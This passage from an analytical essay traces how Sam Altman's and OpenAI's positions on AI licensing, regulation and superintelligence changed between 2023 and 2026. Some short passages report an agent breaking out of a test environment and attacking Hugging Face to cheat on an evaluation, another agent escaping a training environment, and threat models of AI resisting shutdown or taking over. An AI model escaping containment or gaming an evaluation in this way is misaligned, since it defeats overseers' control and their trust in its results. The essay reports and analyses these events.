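They also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. However, companies and open-source projects would need neither licences nor audits for models below a "significant capability threshold". The three founders thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

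They supported building superintelligence because they expected it to make the world much better, and because they believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop. They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost falls every year and the number of developers keeps growing, so stopping would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. These points explain the difficulty better than the risk. The risk they had in mind was presumably that a ban would stop careful developers and leave the work to careless ones.

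The argument is also hard to reconcile with their own proposal. An authority that could find every large training run by tracking chips and electricity use could enforce a halt about as well as it could enforce a licence, at least while training still needed huge data centres. If falling costs eventually made a halt unenforceable, they would make licensing unenforceable too.

### Would licences protect OpenAI?

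At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He said the rules might look strict but only "keep out the little players" who cannot afford to comply. Hawley thought agencies were usually captured and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Altman had already told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that one danger of an agency was that it could impose a burden "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

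His exemption protects companies that stay small, but it does less for a well-funded newcomer about to catch up with OpenAI. The newcomer would need permission under standards that regulators had developed with the existing leaders. As training gets cheaper, a capability threshold would also apply to smaller and smaller developers. But a rule can favour established companies and still be justified. Nuclear licensing is expensive for newcomers too, and few people would abolish it for that reason. If Altman mainly wanted licences as a barrier to competitors, it is also odd that he later argued against them.

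### What OpenAI did in Brussels and Sacramento

In the weeks after the hearing, Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) then reported in TIME that OpenAI had been working to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Perrigo had obtained documents about the company's contacts with EU officials through freedom of information requests. In 2022 OpenAI had repeatedly argued that the law should not treat its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as "high risk". That label brings requirements including transparency, traceability and human oversight, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which reproduces part of the report.

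The lobbying contradicts Altman's words, but less than the headline suggests. He never proposed strict control of systems as weak as GPT-3, and in May he had said openly that existing models should not need licences. But the European requirements OpenAI resisted were not licences. They were fairly close to the published test results and independent audits that he had told the Senate were a great idea even for the models of the day.

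In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Kwon argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Altman did not sign the letter, but the objection to state law fits his position, since he had always asked for a national agency. The bill was milder than his own plan in one respect, since it required no licence. No federal law was in prospect, so insisting on one meant having no binding rules for the time being. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

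### "Disastrous": the 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on winning the AI race against China. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) introduces the transcript by describing Altman as rejecting requirements that developers vet their systems before release. That description is broader than Cruz's question, which was about government approval.

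Altman said that people would switch to a better product from elsewhere if rules held American companies back. Most of his examples concerned limits on training data, data centres and chip manufacturing, which have little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities. He later gave an example that concerned approval, saying that new OpenAI products often reached Europe late because of the long process a model had to go through there.

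Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no and agreed that some policy was good, but said that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He gave no other reason for changing his mind and did not say what he had learned. He still supported some guardrails, outside testing of models, and a single "light touch" federal framework in place of fifty sets of state rules. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI, the executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

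The change is hard to reconcile with what he told Hirono in 2023. If licences are for the more powerful systems on the way to AGI, the case for them should grow stronger as AI improves, and by 2025 it had improved a great deal. Cruz's question was arguably loaded, and Altman might still have accepted a narrow licence for the most dangerous models. But he did not mention one, although approval before release had been the core of his earlier plan. He had also listed the danger of falling behind China in 2023, when he still favoured an agency.

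The politics had also changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, contrasted the friendly questions at this hearing with the focus on safety two years earlier. One guess in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* is that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". This is speculation, but he had also adjusted his description of the danger to his audience in 2023.

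### Back towards mandatory rules

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025 and signed by the company rather than Altman, describes two cases. If AI develops like earlier technologies, ordinary policy will be enough, and most developers should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". If superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, ordinary regulation will not be able to do much, and companies should work closely with the executive branches of several governments. The document does not propose licensing in either case. It treats the extraordinary power of future systems as a reason to expect little from law, although Altman had given that power as the reason for strict legal control in 2023.

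OpenAI also wanted the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety standards, which it compared to building codes and fire standards. The comparison supports binding rules, since builders must follow fire codes by law.

OpenAI published its next large proposal, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the 13-page paper and that Altman compared its ideas to the New Deal. These included public wealth funds, shorter working weeks, auditing and incident reporting. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes on that scale need political effort that OpenAI was not offering. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said senators had heard most of the paper's ideas in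 2023 and 2024.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the paper was better than OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its auditing and reporting proposals. But he pointed out that Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that was attacking Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin's complaint is more damaging than Leicht's, because a vague paper may be an early draft, while spending money against a politician who passed similar rules makes those rules less likely. The spending is evidence about Brockman and the company's allies, though, not about what Altman believes.

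In 2026, Altman supported a federal law without a government veto over AI releases. In June he urged Congress to reject approvals before release and instead fund testing by the Department of Commerce (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). In July he told reporters in Washington that he supported federal legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026).

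By September OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had reviewed it under a voluntary scheme that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman said that OpenAI "of course did it". The White House does not plan to publish the scheme's framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass. Companies can also decline a voluntary review, which they could not do if they needed a licence. Altman told Axios that in 2023 he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework, and he attributed its failure to do so to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress "to do big things". He did not mention that he had since told senators that prior approval would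 be disastrous.

A week later OpenAI went further than Altman had, asking Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The proposal brings back much of the 2023 plan, but not necessarily the licence, because a law can require a company to test a model before release without letting any official forbid the release.

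| Part of the May 2023 plan | Altman, 2025 and 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that an agency can withdraw | Dropped; he opposed government approval before release | Not clearly restored by "evaluation gates" |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Kept, with voluntary review and publicly funded testing | Mandatory |
| Independent audits | Kept, as outside testing that companies choose to have | Mandatory independent assessment |
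| Lighter rules for less capable systems | Kept, and widened to a light touch for the whole industry | Kept, since the rules depend on capability |
| An international authority with powers of inspection | Replaced by closer work with national safety institutes | Not part of a request for national rules |

In mid-September Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping (Constantin, 2026, in *Sam Altman*). ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes him describing AI development as "walking a narrow middle path". In 2023 he had proposed that the leading developers agree on a limit, backed by a new organisation. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and it can speed up again at any time.

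In early October, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" because of its benefits, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). In 2015, he had given special thanks to Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for reading drafts of his essay on regulation. Accepting some harm is reasonable for fraud or software faults, which society can repair afterwards, but it doesn't address the risk that first led Altman to want an agency, which was that a single failure could be final.

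Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, objected the next day that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies. Altman's opinions still matter to legislators who ask for his advice, as the senators did in 2023 and 2025. But none of his proposals binds OpenAI until a legislature enacts it. When he spoke to Axios in September 2026, Congress had still not passed the basic framework he had expected three years earlier.

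## Superintelligence as abundance: the essays of 2024 and 2025

While Altman was changing what he asked of governments, he also published short essays about the wealth and discoveries he expected from superintelligence. He posted the first, *The Intelligence Age*, on his personal blog on 23 September 2024. In it he predicted "massive prosperity" and said that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace.

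His reason was that "deep learning worked". Deep learning is the method behind systems such as ChatGPT, in which a network with many layers of adjustable numbers learns patterns from examples. Altman wrote that it improved predictably with more computing power and data, and that people kept putting more resources into it. He believed it could learn any distribution of data, or in effect the rules that produce the data. If he was right, the hardest discovery had already been made, and reaching superintelligence was mostly a matter of building enough chips, data centres and electricity supply. He therefore wanted computing power to become cheap and abundant, although Lovely had pointed out months earlier that this abundance undercut Altman's 2023 reason for hurrying.

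However, the predictable improvement is in how accurately a model guesses the next piece of text. Nobody could tell from that trend when a model would prove a theorem or run a laboratory, so Altman was much more confident than the evidence he cited justified. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that a significant number of technical experts thought other kinds of machine learning would be needed. Their doubts now look less justified than his confidence, because a deep learning system has since solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

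In the most quoted sentence, Altman said it was possible that superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. Counting from the day he published, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030 and 3,000 days on 10 December 2032. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, took 3,000 as the minimum for "a few thousand" and pointed out that anything short of 10,000 days, which would run into 2052, could also qualify. Altman and his co-founders had already written in May 2023 that AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years, so the 3,000-day reading hardly changed his timeline.

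Altman admitted that AI would "not be an entirely positive story". He expected significant changes in the labour market, but did not fear that people would run out of things to do. He also warned that without enough infrastructure AI would be scarce, so that countries would fight wars over it and it would mostly serve the rich. He left out the danger he had written about in 2015, that a superintelligent system might escape human control. The omission matters because building faster is the remedy if scarcity is the main danger, but it may also make a loss of control more likely.

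### What he meant by AGI in 2025

In *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its attention to superintelligence. TIME presented this alongside OpenAI's older definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Some enthusiasts concluded that OpenAI had already built AGI, and later that month Altman told them to lower their expectations, as Fortune (2025) reported. His post had not said that OpenAI had built AGI, but he had helped to start the rumour.

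In *Three Observations*, published in February, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term". He now generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This is an easier standard to meet than the earlier one, which required outperforming people at most valuable work. He imagined a software agent that, with a lot of supervision, could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. In a footnote he said that he did not mean to alter the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which gave the term a contractual meaning that the essay could not change.

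The observations were about economics. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He argued that continued spending would still be worthwhile because value grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence increases. Suppose intelligence is *I* = ln *R*, where *R* is resources. If value grew only as e^*I*, it would equal *R*, and doubling the spending would double the value. Value has to grow faster than that for the return per dollar to rise as investment grows. Altman cited scaling laws as evidence for the logarithmic relationship but gave no evidence for his claim about value.

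He also wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. In his own example, the price per token, a small piece of text, fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold annual fall would have reduced it by a factor of only about 32 over eighteen months.

Altman accepted a trade-off between safety and individual empowerment, and wanted to lean towards empowerment as AGI approached, including through more open-source releases. He thought the likely alternative was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. That risk is a real argument for spreading the technology, but the argument addresses only the danger from people who control AI, not Alexander's 2015 worry that nobody would control it.

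By August Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term", in a CNBC interview that Lockwood cites in a collection of AI forecasts. He said that people used too many definitions, and that one based on the share of the world's work an AI could do kept shifting as work changed. In September he offered the German newspaper Die Welt a more concrete test for superintelligence. According to Fortune (2025), he thought that in "another couple of years" AI would plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. This test is better than his definitions of AGI because outsiders can check a discovery. But it is far less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since a machine could pass it in a single field.

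### The claim that takeoff had begun

Altman's essay of 10 June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return. The singularity is a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows. He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the world was so far much less strange than one would expect.

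Altman described several self-reinforcing processes. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people were still doing much of the work. The money AI earns pays for more data centres. Eventually robots might mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chips and data centres, until the cost of intelligence fell close to the cost of electricity.

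He expected all this to feel gradual because people quickly get used to new abilities. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He also wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. In 2015 he had feared that progress would suddenly "go vertical", but he now treated the apparent steepness as a result of the observer's position on the curve.

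Altman's point about curves is correct but gives little comfort. If a system's ability doubles every year, the coming year will always add as much as all the years before it, so the past will always look flat, even in the year before a disaster. Altman also imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. A decade in a month is 120 times the present speed. That would bend the curve sharply upwards and be the fast takeoff that, in 2023, he had hoped to avoid.

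Altman wrote that agents doing "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, systems able to figure out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He discussed problems more openly than in the previous essay, writing that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that a small misalignment in a product with hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm.

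Near the end he proposed that people first solve alignment, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misalignment was a social media feed, which serves users' short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of their long-term wishes. He said developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in any person, company or country. He did not say what they should do if they reached superintelligence before solving alignment.

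### Objections, and a sympathetic reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, answered the essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thought the calm Altman described was what one should expect before a storm, because superintelligence would make the world strange only once it was built. Altman had reassured readers that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so Altman had promised little more than that people would be alive.

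Mowshowitz objected most strongly to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He wrote that nobody adapts to being beheaded, and that people cannot adapt their way out of competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Altman cited the industrial revolution, after which workers found new jobs. But people remained the most capable minds after earlier machines arrived, and they moved to work the machines could not do. If AI is better at everything, it can do the new jobs too, except those that people specifically want a human to do. Mowshowitz compared this to chess, where a person working with a computer could for a short time beat a computer alone, but later added nothing. For the same reason, he doubted that people would gradually "merge" with machines.

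Mowshowitz summarized Altman's plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and then muddling through. Altman gave no method for aligning such systems. He wanted users to have a lot of freedom and AI to follow what people collectively want, but these goals conflict whenever a user wants something that society does not. He said society should set the "broad bounds" and start discussing them soon, but he didn't say what he thought they should be. Mowshowitz did defend Altman for mentioning that a richer world could consider new policies without naming any, because he thought it sensible not to start fights over painful choices before anyone has to make them.

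The reply about lakes is witty but does little to weaken Altman's argument. The objection about adaptation is serious because a gentle transition depends on people adapting, and Altman inferred that they would cope with superintelligence from how they coped with much weaker technology. The feed example also makes alignment look easier than it is. Companies know how to make a feed serve long-term preferences and choose not to, whereas Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, was most concerned that developers would be unable to align superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, replied that Altman was wildly optimistic but had described the right target.

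A more sympathetic response came from fasterplease, a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* leans towards accepting the "gentle" thesis, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory into the economy and raise productivity. However, it doubts Altman's dates, because it finds no sign of such a short timeline in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. Its reason for expecting a gentle transition conflicts with Altman's. Technology spreads slowly when people have to reorganize their firms around it, but Altman was predicting systems that would do much of that work themselves.

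### The forecasts that have come due

On 28 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at these goals. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal and kept the March 2028 target for the researcher.

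The company set this target and judged for itself whether it had met it, and there is no agreed standard for what an AI intern must be able to do. The automated researcher promised for 2028 would have to choose problems and finish long projects, and an intern's work is only indirect evidence of whether an AI could do that.

The forecast of novel insights in 2026 has come true. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, from Conversations with Tyler, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed the first "glimmer of AI doing new science" and that GPT-6 might bring a large leap. The clearest case since then is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. AI has now proved it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the proof sent the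 mathematical world into disarray because it seemed to show that AI can make scientific discoveries on its own.

The proof also comes close to Altman's test for superintelligence, though it is always possible that mathematicians would have found it eventually. Altman did not expect the robots until 2027. Agents did arrive in 2025, but his January forecast that they might "materially change the output of companies" that year is harder to judge because he gave no measure of output.

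### Catastrophe, six weeks after the gentle singularity

On 22 July 2025 Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation in Washington and described three kinds of catastrophe. Someone hostile might get superintelligence before others had a system strong enough to defend against it, and use it to design a biological weapon, bring down the power grid or empty people's bank accounts. An AI might resist being switched off, as in science fiction films. Or AI might take over by accident as people came to depend on its advice. He mentioned young people who felt unable to make any decision without ChatGPT, and imagined a president who could not understand an AI's recommendations or improve on them.

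Altman's concern about an accidental takeover was new. In 2015 he had worried about machines that would harm people while pursuing some other goal, but now he thought people could lose control even to a machine that gave everybody good advice. In October he told Cowen that AI persuading people by accident worried him more than a deliberate takeover. In March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted that chief executives, presidents and top scientists would become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. He also thought the cognitive capacity inside data centres might exceed the human capacity outside them by late 2028.

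Altman's public mood swung widely that summer. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July, and he expected it to be "hugely positive". The previous week, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed with Altman because the agent had not set its own goals and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson's distinction is sound but less reassuring than it seems, because the agent was pursuing an assigned task by means nobody had intended, which is the behaviour Altman had warned about in 2015.

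By September his warnings were much plainer. In a post on X he named two outcomes that people must avoid: losing control of AI, and letting one person, company or country use it to gain enormous power, according to Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. He wanted safety techniques to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". Nine days later he told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Taken literally, that would rule out building superintelligence, because nobody can reduce the risk to zero. In October he told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI. The two statements are compatible only if people can tell beforehand which harms they will be able to repair.

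In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman asked all the leading laboratories to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This revises Altman's 2025 proposal to solve alignment first and then spread superintelligence widely.

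They suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity can be used to compare models tested on the same text, but it is a poor guide to how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. It also does not measure what a model can do with tools or many copies of itself.

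Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or give a penalty for breaking the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. He is right that it currently imposes none. But OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

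### Explanations for the change in tone

Altman attributes his greater optimism to experience. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to worry much more about AI concentrating power in a few hands (Fortune, 2025). He had come to expect that AI would make very many people more capable, because he saw this happening with ChatGPT. He had given senators a similar explanation in May, saying he had learned more about how the world works.

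If experience with AI systems drives Altman's views, he should become more worried when those systems behave badly, and in 2026 he largely did. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported on an August interview about slowing down, in which he told TIME that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps". The strictest proposals followed the September pause. His cheerful podcast appearance, published just after the Hugging Face attack, fits this pattern less well. Experience with weak systems is also a poor guide to superintelligence, as Soares objected in 2023.

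Other writers pointed to OpenAI's fundraising. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, the company was reportedly about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which Axios thought gave him plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could become. Siegler also considered the funding round, but thought the essay was most likely timed for the UN General Assembly, as a call for governments to help with power and infrastructure. The timing is suggestive, and the essay's main request would have benefited OpenAI directly. But the company also needed investors in 2023, when Altman signed the statement on extinction, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, when he called for limits. Commercial interest can explain an optimistic essay more easily than it can explain the whole sequence of statements, unless one assumes that warnings attract investors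 as well as promises do.

The remaining explanation is that Altman says different things to different people. According to fasterplease, *The Gentle Singularity* was a reply to public anxiety. Amodei had just warned of 20 per cent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively. The contrast with the Federal Reserve speech six weeks later supports this explanation, as does Altman's answer about jobs at the Senate in 2023. Yet he has also described both the benefits and the risks to the same audience. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra in August 2026, he said that AI leaders had "not done a very good job" of explaining the technology's benefits (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*, 2026). He also warned there that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave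 everyone else without a say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).
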